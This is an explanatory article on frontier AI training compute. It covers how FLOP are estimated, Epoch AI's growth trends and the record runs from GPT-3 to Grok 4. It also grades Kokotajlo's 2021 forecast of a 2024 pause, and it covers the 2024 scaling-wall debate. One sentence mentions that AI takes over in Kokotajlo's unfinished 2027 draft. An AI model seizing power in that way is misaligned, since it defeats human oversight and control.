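# The shift from larger AI training runs to agents and deployment, and whether training compute is growing again

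## What training compute measures and how fast it has grown

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The largest training run with a public estimate used about 500 trillion trillion FLOP. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many forecasts of AI progress assume that this growth will continue, but in 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo forecast a pause around 2024. Testing such a forecast takes care, because "models are getting bigger" can refer to several quantities that do not always grow together.

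### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters are the numbers in the function that training adjusts.

Pre-training comes first and usually takes most of the compute. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model Meta released in 2024, was pre-trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that a model at this stage has learned the structure of language and a great deal of factual knowledge but does not yet follow instructions.

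Post-training does this. Meta's team put the model through several rounds, training it first on examples of good answers and then on pairs of answers where people had preferred one to the other. This stage also added tool use and improved coding and reasoning. Developers have since added a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks with checkable answers and training reinforces whatever led to correct answers.

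Inference means running the finished model, with its parameters fixed, to produce output. This includes every reply to a user and any text a developer generates with a model for its own research.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that passing one token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about another 4 FLOP per parameter. Each token therefore takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter in training and 2 at inference. A developer uses the training compute once but needs inference compute for as long as people use the model, which gives it a reason to keep popular models small.

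### Why more compute has tended to give better models

The case for spending more rests on scaling laws, patterns that researchers found by training models of many sizes and plotting the results. Kaplan and colleagues measured loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Loss fell smoothly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, over eight orders of magnitude, provided that model size and data grew too. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and the next tenfold increase takes 11% off what remains, so returns diminish. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the compute.

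Developers have paid for those steps because small differences in loss can accompany large differences in what a model can do. Before training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's team trained small models on budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP and fitted how loss on a set of science questions fell as compute rose. They then used these and older models to fit how accuracy rose as loss fell. Their forecast for the full model, which used about 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run, was only slightly too low. This result covers only one benchmark, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, cautions against reading a power law as a universal theorem, because the slope differs between experimental settings and loss cannot fall below a certain level however much compute is used. These laws also concern pre-training, so they don't show how much a developer would gain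 by spending the same compute on post-training or inference.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

Where a developer publishes the size of its model and its dataset, a short formula is enough:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

For Llama 3.1 405B, this rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens give 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23. Researchers often calculate their published figures with the same rule, so these matches are limited evidence that it is accurate.

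Counting only active parameters matters for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, lists an open model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, its training compute comes to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 30 times too high, and would rank the model above Llama 3.1 405B.

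The formula is usually applied only to pre-training, so it leaves out the compute used in post-training. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. DeepSeek trained it further to make the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which Epoch AI puts at 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP in total. These estimates imply that the further training added a little under a fifth to the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.

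The second method estimates compute from the hardware, as number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time. Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a run actually achieves, and it falls well short of 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips and achieved about 400 trillion FLOP per second on each, or 41% of the peak. At that rate the whole cluster performs 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second and needs about 67 days of uninterrupted training to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An outsider who knew the chips and the duration but not the size of the model could estimate the total by multiplying the cluster's speed by the time. In *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, Epoch AI prefers the first method where the data allow it, because the second often requires a guess at utilisation. Large runs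 typically achieve 30–50%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now disclose few of these details for their leading models, so Epoch AI estimates the models' training compute from their benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is public, then finds the compute at which the curve matches the undisclosed model's score. Its final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. In a test on models with known compute, leaving each out of the fit in turn, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Better algorithms can also bias the estimates upwards, because they let newer models reach a given score with less compute. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, because part of their score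 comes from extra computation at inference.

Epoch AI assigns its estimates to three confidence levels, with 90% ranges of 3×, 10× and 31× in either direction. A fully disclosed model like Llama 3.1 405B belongs in the narrowest band. GPT-4 belongs in the widest, because the estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports about its chips and training time; taken literally, the band runs from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. Estimates also change. In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but a table that runs to September of that year lists it at 2.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. A twofold difference between two undisclosed models is therefore very weak evidence that one used more compute than the other, though a tenfold difference is stronger evidence.

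### Fivefold growth a year

Training compute for the largest language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% range of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is roughly 10,000×. Epoch estimated the rate by fitting a line to the logarithm of training compute against release date, using models that ranked among the five largest by compute at release.

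The growth rate of training compute depends heavily on which models are counted. Using data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for all notable language models had grown 9.5× a year since 2017, but much of that growth came from language models starting low and catching up with the rest of AI. For the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0× a year around mid-2020, when they had caught up. For the ten largest AI models of any kind, training compute grew 4.2× a year after 2018.

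The increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits a growth rate of 4× to 5× a year well. The models came out less than three years apart, and GPT-4 used an estimated 68 times as much compute, or about 4.5× a year. Epoch AI also projected forward from GPT-3 to estimate the compute of the largest model by GPT-4's release in March 2023. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP and growth of 5× gives 3 × 10^25, and the estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. This is an easy test to pass, because the rates came from data that already included GPT-4. A forecaster using only models older than GPT-3 would have had to allow for growth of 3× to 7× a year.

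Against a line that starts at GPT-3 and rises exactly 5× a year, the record-setting runs compare as follows, with compute and chip numbers from Epoch AI:

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute, FLOP | GPT-3 grown at 5× a year, FLOP | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10,000 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 6,144 |
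| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 57,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 200,000 |

Every later model falls below the line because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time, with nearly three times the compute of the next-largest language model, Google's Meena. The overall trend, drawn through the five largest models, starts lower than GPT-3. This helps explain why that trend has risen 10,000-fold while Grok 4 used only about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

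The compute used in the largest known training run has grown unevenly, which a fitted line does not show. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra, fourteen months passed without a larger known run. Then xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI puts at 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is seven times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and about what growth of 5× a year would have produced over the same period. A year without a new record is therefore weak evidence that growth has stopped. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4, by then fourteen months old. The average growth rate since 2020 cannot settle whether developers have paused larger training runs or have not disclosed them.

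The growth has come from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. For the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew by 1.69× a year, the length of runs by 1.53× and the speed of each chip by 1.41×. Multiplying these gives about 3.6× a year, a little under the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group, because many models lack data on one or more of the factors. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Among the five largest models, the group behind the 5× figure, more chips account for nearly half. Longer runs cannot contribute indefinitely, since Epoch AI calculates that a run of more than about nine months stops making economic sense.

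### Four quantities that can move apart

The largest known training run is the one that produced the released model with the highest published estimate of training compute. It shows the scale at least one developer has reached, but the resulting model may not be the best available. In February 2025, a week after Grok 3 came out, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its most capable model at the time, which was trained with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a tenth of Grok 3's compute. Epoch AI based this estimate on Anthropic's comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Even at the top of that range, Grok 3 used more than three times as much compute. The training compute of the leading model is therefore a separate measure, which can stay flat or fall while the largest known run grows.

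Parameter count is a poor stand-in for both. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend extra compute mostly on larger models, using 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data for ten times the compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, or about threefold each for the same tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) and over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia that Epoch AI estimates took about 50% more compute than Chinchilla.

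This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that many developers now deliberately go far beyond this ratio, because a small model with a long training run is cheap to serve. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training took over five times as much compute as GPT-3's, although the model is less than a twentieth of the size. A fall in parameter count therefore doesn't by itself show that training compute has fallen.

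The last quantity is a developer's total R&D compute, which includes all the work around the final run, such as failed runs, experiments with new methods and the generation of training data. Meta's team trained a series of small models to choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP figure for that model excludes them. Public figures on total R&D compute are scarce, and the nearest substitute is total spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Its compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. This spending also covers serving users, so R&D compute may have grown at a different rate. Still, a developer with a fast-growing budget could easily run many more experiments without making its final training runs larger.

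### Who uses the figures

Forecasters use training compute to help predict what AI will be able to do. In 2024, before reasoning models became widespread, Epoch AI called it the best available predictor of broad capabilities. Lawmakers also find it convenient because a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. The EU AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for identifying models that pose "systemic risks". A US executive order also tied reporting duties to compute (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024, *Tracking large-scale AI models*), but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

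More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently place above or below that level, which complicates its use as a legal threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP. If the compute used in the largest training run keeps growing 4.6× a year, the count reaches about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. If investment levels off once developers have finished the clusters that were under construction in 2025, and only one or two developers sustain even that level, the count reaches 61 by 2030.

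## A 2021 forecast that models would stop growing in 2024

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted an essay called *What 2026 looks like* on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, described the most plausible 2022 he could think of, then described 2023 as if that had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He expected reality to diverge from the story quickly and did not offer every detail as a prediction, but his claims about model size are specific enough to check.

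### The forecast year by year

Kokotajlo predicted that in 2022 OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would all have models about as large as GPT-3 that learned from images and video as well as text. By 2023, the largest models would have about half a trillion parameters, roughly three times as many as GPT-3. Training one would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, take a year and use a significant share of the chips Nvidia makes. Developers would find it hard to build larger models.

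Kokotajlo predicted that growth would stop in 2024, with no substantially bigger models appearing. Companies would instead spend their money on fine-tuning existing models and on distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. He put the most compute used in any single training run at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 160 times GPT-3's total. For 2025, he wrote, "Making models bigger is not what's cool anymore." He expected researchers to make models run longer before answering, in arrangements he called bureaucracies.

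In the story's 2026, developers train bigger models for longer, on a growing collection of games, and AI assistants finally do useful work. Investors put in large sums, and chips, which became easier to buy in 2024, run short again. Because the pause ends in the story, larger training runs in 2026 would fit the forecast, and a lasting halt would count against it. Kokotajlo also did not think that a pause in model size would hold AI back for long. In a later comment, he said that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027.

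Kokotajlo was vaguer about when growth would resume. In his forecast, the largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023 and are not substantially bigger in 2024, yet the 2025 entry says they have trillions. Both can be true only if models grew at least fourfold within about a year, while larger models were falling out of favor. In an interview about the essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he got the "trillions" by extrapolating the growth he had seen in work by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had forecast how much compute developers would be willing to buy. The 2026 entry gives no figure for size or compute, so the 5 × 10^25 FLOP for 2024 is the firmest number in the essay and the best one to test.

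### What Kokotajlo meant by a bureaucracy

Kokotajlo used the term "prompt programming" for writing ordinary programs that send instructions to a language model and use the text it returns. A bureaucracy is a program that combines many of these calls, using the model's answer to one as input for the next. The name compares the program to an office, where each employee does a small task and the organisation combines the results.

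In his example, a user tells an assistant to buy a USB stick. One bureaucracy receives the request and activates a shopping skill. This "smart buyer" skill is itself a smaller bureaucracy, which searches the web, perhaps compares the prices and reviews of a few products, and places the order. Another skill might build a personal website from the user's files. Part of the attraction was that a working app would produce a lot of data for training better models.

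In the story, these systems take about four years to become useful. By 2024, some of them use each pass through the model to write notes for the next, but they lose track of the task and drift into gibberish. Fine-tuning produces some impressive results, but the systems still fail too often on most tasks. In 2025, developers stop relying on prompts alone and build the language model into a larger system with other trained parts. They then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, starting with the strategy game Diplomacy. The assistants of 2026 use the same technology.

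Kokotajlo told Collier that the notes correspond to what researchers now call chain of thought, and the bureaucracies to agent frameworks, in which one agent calls another and a third reviews the work. He added that he had been wrong about the training method, because developers used problems in mathematics, coding and web research rather than games.

Bureaucracies help explain the pause because they use more inference compute, not more training compute. An assistant that makes fifty calls to finish a task uses roughly fifty times as much inference compute as one that makes a single call, but its developer doesn't need to train a larger model. A company that can improve its product this way has less reason to pay for a bigger training run.

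### Why he expected a pause

Kokotajlo's reasons were cost, chip supply and time, which he mentioned in passing, mostly in the entry for 2023. These limits reinforce each other. If a run already takes a significant share of Nvidia's output, a run with ten times as many chips may need more than Nvidia makes. Training ten times as long on the same number of chips would take a decade.

Money was a weaker limit. In the story, developers earn back their training costs within about a year. But Kokotajlo expected their willingness to spend to grow a little more slowly than Cotra did. He also expected demand to weaken by 2024, when chatbots in the story have already reached most of the people who want them, user growth slows, and the hype fades.

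By his own figures, the cost barrier would fall. He wrote that by 2025, better methods would cut the compute needed to pre-train a giant model to a tenth of what it was in 2020, and each unit of compute would cost a tenth as much, so a model that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million. If the price of compute falls tenfold in five years, a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs about 60% less in 2025 than in 2023, and the 2023 budget buys four times as much compute in 2026. Better methods would also let models keep improving while training compute stays flat.

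### The largest models of 2023 and 2024

The models that competed for the lead in these two years had similar training compute, according to Epoch AI:

| Model (developer) | Release | Estimated training compute, FLOP | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Reported chips and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google DeepMind) | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores and hardware details |
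| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Published parameters and tokens |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10^25 | Training time, hardware and company statements |

Kokotajlo's figure for 2024 equals the estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, and no model released in 2024 has a higher estimate, though OpenAI's reasoning model o1 has none. The exact match is partly luck. The highest estimate in the table is only 2.4 times the lowest, which is within the error of the benchmark method, so the estimates are too imprecise to tell which model used the most compute. But they do indicate that none of the six was likely to be another tenfold increase in compute over GPT-4.

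A simple extrapolation would mostly have done worse than Kokotajlo's forecast. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 5× a year gives 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, ten times too high, and growth of 4× gives 1.8 × 10^26. Growth of 3×, the lowest rate that a forecaster working from models older than GPT-3 would have had to allow for, gives the same 5 × 10^25 as Kokotajlo's forecast, so someone who expected slow, steady growth could have reached that number too. But the record had already reached 5 × 10^25 by the end of 2023 and then stayed there for a year, as Kokotajlo's story of fast growth followed by a pause implies. Steady growth of 3× a year would have put it at only 1.6 × 10^25 at the end of 2023.

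His parameter counts are harder to judge. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, more than three times Kokotajlo's figure for 2023. But GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture-of-experts model, and Kokotajlo told a reader of the essay that he expected slower growth in dense networks, which use every parameter on every token. The nearest match among dense models is Llama 3.1 405B, which came out a year late. If a dense model with half a trillion parameters took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the 6 FLOP rule implies about 17 trillion training tokens. Meta used 15.6 trillion for Llama. Kokotajlo gave no figure for data, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

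He did not foresee that leading models would shrink. Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. If models had kept growing as they did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest would have had close to 10 trillion by then. OpenAI and Anthropic published neither number, so Erdil based his estimates on prices and speeds. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4, $30 for GPT-4 Turbo and $10 for GPT-4o. It served GPT-4o at 100–150 tokens per second and GPT-4 Turbo at no more than 55. A model that is faster and cheaper to run is probably smaller, although Erdil warned that his figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

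### Why the models clustered near GPT-4

The size of the available clusters limited how much compute a training run could use. In *100,000 H100 Clusters*, a June 2024 analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel and Nishball (2024) responded to the complaint that AI had stagnated since GPT-4. They argued that no one had yet been able to put far more compute into a single model. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on about 20,000 Nvidia A100 chips (Epoch AI uses a figure of 25,000).

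The H100 was about three times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but the largest training clusters before 2024 had about 30,000 H100s, according to *What o3 becomes by 2028*, a LessWrong post on training hardware. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 of them deliver 8 × 10^25 FLOP in four months, and 30,000 deliver 1.3 × 10^26. A company that trained one model on its whole cluster for four months could therefore reach four to six times GPT-4's compute. Most companies, including Meta, used fewer chips or trained for less time.

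The next step was a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which Patel and Nishball calculated could deliver 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, nearly 30 times GPT-4's total. The servers alone would cost more than $4 billion. The cluster would also need about 150 megawatts, more than any single data centre building could then supply to a new customer, and the chips had to be close together to exchange data quickly. No better site was available, so xAI was converting an old factory in Memphis. Failures would also be frequent. If each chip's network link fails once in five years on average, a 100,000-chip cluster has its first failure after 26 minutes. Developers had to solve these problems before they could make a much larger run, so the record for training compute could stay flat for a year or more and then jump.

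Many of the companies training large models in this period were also still catching up with OpenAI. For them, a model on GPT-4's scale was a large step up, even though it did not set a new record for training compute. Patel and Nishball noted that Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B used about as much compute as GPT-4 or more but did not surpass it, and they blamed weaker architectures.

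OpenAI was already ahead and had acquired more compute since GPT-4. According to Patel and Nishball, it used most of the extra on smaller models that were cheaper to run, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and had only recently begun training its next, larger model. In *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober*, Willison relayed the writer Drew Breunig's mid-2024 observation that the best models were converging on GPT-4's level of ability and competing on speed and price.

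Erdil attributed this mainly to demand. Once ChatGPT had brought in millions of users, the cost of serving them led developers to train smaller models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which has as many parameters as Llama 2 70B but took far more compute to train. Other changes also favoured smaller models. The Chinchilla results had already led developers to put less of their compute into parameters and more into data, and models that write out long chains of reasoning have to produce each token cheaply. Developers could also spend compute on generating better training data, which improves a model without enlarging it.

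Erdil thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, which would match Kokotajlo's forecast closely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has contradicted this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and that its training did not involve a larger or more expensive model in any way.

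None of these causes meant that models had stopped growing for good. In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, because the switch to Chinchilla's ratio could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so sharply again. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* similarly argues that pre-training growth had paused, not ended. Companies needed time to build data centres, and meanwhile researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

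### How others have graded the forecast

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), posted on LessWrong in February, is the most systematic grading. It split the entries for 2022 to 2024 into separate predictions and scored each from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty. A difficulty of 1 meant that people generally knew the prediction already, and 5 meant that there was no trend to go on. Multiplying the two scores gave a "smartness" score. The evaluator spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition with a few web searches, and changed some scores after showing them to the forecaster Eli Lifland.

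| Verdict | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Predictions scored | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The evaluator's table gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which should be 9 and 7. A commenter noticed this but wrongly concluded that the overall total should be 37 instead of 35. The evaluator also reported an average correctness of 1.43 out of 2, but the counts in the table give 1.34. With these errors corrected, the forecast was still more than half right and less accurate for later years.

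For comparison, the evaluator cited a report by the research group Arb that scored Isaac Asimov's predictions on the same scale. Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, while Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 and 3.37. The evaluator called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo at most about three.

The evaluator found three predictions most impressive: that revenue would cover training costs within about a year, that nothing substantially bigger would appear in 2024, and that the largest run would use about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The two about 2024 are hardly independent, since Kokotajlo presented the compute figure as a consequence of models not growing, so counting both credits him twice for one insight. The evidence for that figure was also weak at first. The evaluator compared it with DeepSeek-V3, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,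 which would have made the forecast more than ten times too high. A commenter suggested Grok-2 instead, at 3 × 10^25, and the evaluator agreed. Neither was the largest run, but Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B support the high rating.

Scott Alexander, who worked with Kokotajlo on the scenario AI 2027, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date might take the whole essay for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

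Collier was also impressed but challenged Kokotajlo on 2024. She told him that developers had turned towards efficiency that year but had also trained some bigger models, and that the chip shortage had continued. He accepted both points. She did not name the models, but xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 fit her description. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, both were pre-trained in 2024, each on about 100,000 H100s and possibly with about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, six times Kokotajlo's figure. Both came out in February 2025.

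Kokotajlo's forecast for 2024 was therefore right if models count from their release, but wrong by the end of the year if they count from their training. He wrote that "we don't see anything substantially bigger", and no company released a substantially bigger model that year. He also wrote that companies would fine-tune and distil their models rather than train new or bigger ones. That was wrong, because Meta and xAI trained new models on GPT-4's scale, and at least two companies were training much larger ones before the end of the year.

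Kokotajlo had expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024. The evaluator found seven new chip factories that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none seemed able to make the most advanced ones. Collier believed that nearly all the relevant factories were late and that the shortage had worsened, especially for the fast memory that AI chips need. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how quickly companies could build factories and how much AI would help design chips. He added that his predictions had been too imprecise to tell exactly how wrong he was.

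### Whether his reasons were right

Chip supply comes closest to the real explanation, but not in the way Kokotajlo described. In his story, the shortage eases in 2024 and models still do not grow, so something else must be holding developers back. In reality, the shortage continued, and developers began much larger runs anyway once they had assembled 100,000 chips. The tightest limit was how many chips a company could power and connect in one place, and the world's total chip output mattered less.

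Cost was a weaker reason for models to stop growing than Kokotajlo thought. He had the price of a leading model roughly right for 2023, when, as Collier noted, training costs passed $100 million. But companies were willing to pay far more. By mid-2024 several were racing to build clusters with more than $4 billion of servers each. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's later review of Cotra's forecasts, which found that she was "pretty close" on willingness to spend. So Kokotajlo was probably wrong to go lower than Cotra.

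The same review found that algorithmic progress ran at 200% a year, far above Cotra's estimate of 30%. Kokotajlo assumed a tenfold saving over five years, which is faster than her estimate but still only about 58% a year. If Alexander's figure is right, developers could improve their models without larger runs far more easily than Kokotajlo supposed. That would strengthen the case for expecting a pause in model growth. Kokotajlo mentioned algorithmic progress but did not give it as a reason for the pause.

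Time mattered too, but the delay came from finding power, putting up buildings and making the networks reliable, rather than from long training runs. He had expected the largest models to take a year to train, whereas GPT-4 took about three months.

His forecast of demand was nearly the opposite of what happened. He expected chatbots to run out of new users and companies to lose some of their enthusiasm. Instead, demand grew so quickly that the cost of serving users became a reason to build smaller models. Companies did find better uses for their compute than one enormous run, as he had forecast, but because their products were popular.

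Kokotajlo deserves credit for predicting in 2021 that the visible growth of models would stop in 2024, at a particular scale, and that developers would turn to making models run longer. The forecast is weaker evidence that he understood what controls the size of training runs, because his account leaves out two of the main causes, the cost of serving a mass market and the time needed to build large sites. He told Collier that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

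A limit on what companies were willing to pay might have lasted for years, but a shortage of large sites ends when the sites open, and the pressure to keep models small eases as chips become cheaper to run. The causes that held in 2024 therefore give at least as much reason to expect growth to return as the ones Kokotajlo gave. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts one generation of 2026 models at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or 26 times Kokotajlo's figure for 2024, though this is an outsider's estimate.

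## GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4, the larger training runs of 2025

By the end of 2024, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had each used several times GPT-4's compute to train a single model. Neither model was released until February 2025, but by November 2024 people inside OpenAI were already telling journalists that theirs was a disappointment. The models released over the next eight months were the first real test of whether larger training runs were still worth the money.

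### The dispute over pre-training

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's models were improving more slowly and that the company was changing its strategy in response. The article was about Orion, the model that became GPT-4.5. According to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. Employees who had used it found the improvement far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and one said it might not beat earlier models at coding. Bloomberg then reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule.

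These reports relied on anonymous employees, but Reuters had a named source, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling. He said in *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In December he gave his reason in a talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference in Vancouver. He argued that compute keeps growing but data does not, because "we have but one internet", so pre-training as people knew it would end (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

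The heads of the laboratories disagreed. Altman posted that "there is no wall", and Anthropic told Booth (2024), in *Has AI Progress Really Slowed Down?*, that it had seen no deviation from scaling laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more careful on a podcast, in remarks that Willison (2024) reposted from Bloomberg. He called the laws "empirical regularities" and said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain. At an industry conference covered in Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*, Ali Ghodsi of the software company Databricks said that ever-larger models were too expensive to be practical, whether or not there was a wall.

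Amodei and Sutskever both had a commercial interest in the debate over larger training runs. Booth noted that Amodei had said Anthropic would have "failed deeply" if it could not produce more powerful models. Sutskever had just founded Safe Superintelligence, which had less money and compute than its rivals and would benefit if compute mattered less.

The two sides were also partly arguing about different things, because scaling laws predict a model's loss and the OpenAI employees were complaining about its usefulness, especially for coding. The employees were also comparing the new model's improvement with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 68 times GPT-3's compute, while OpenAI was aiming for only about ten times GPT-4's compute with its next model. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, a 68-fold increase cuts loss by 19% and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%,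 so the employees should have expected a much smaller step even if the law held exactly. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, told Booth that people he had spoken to at OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for models that could already write a PhD thesis.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he thought scaling was continuing if one also counted the compute a model uses when it answers (quoted in Willison, 2024).

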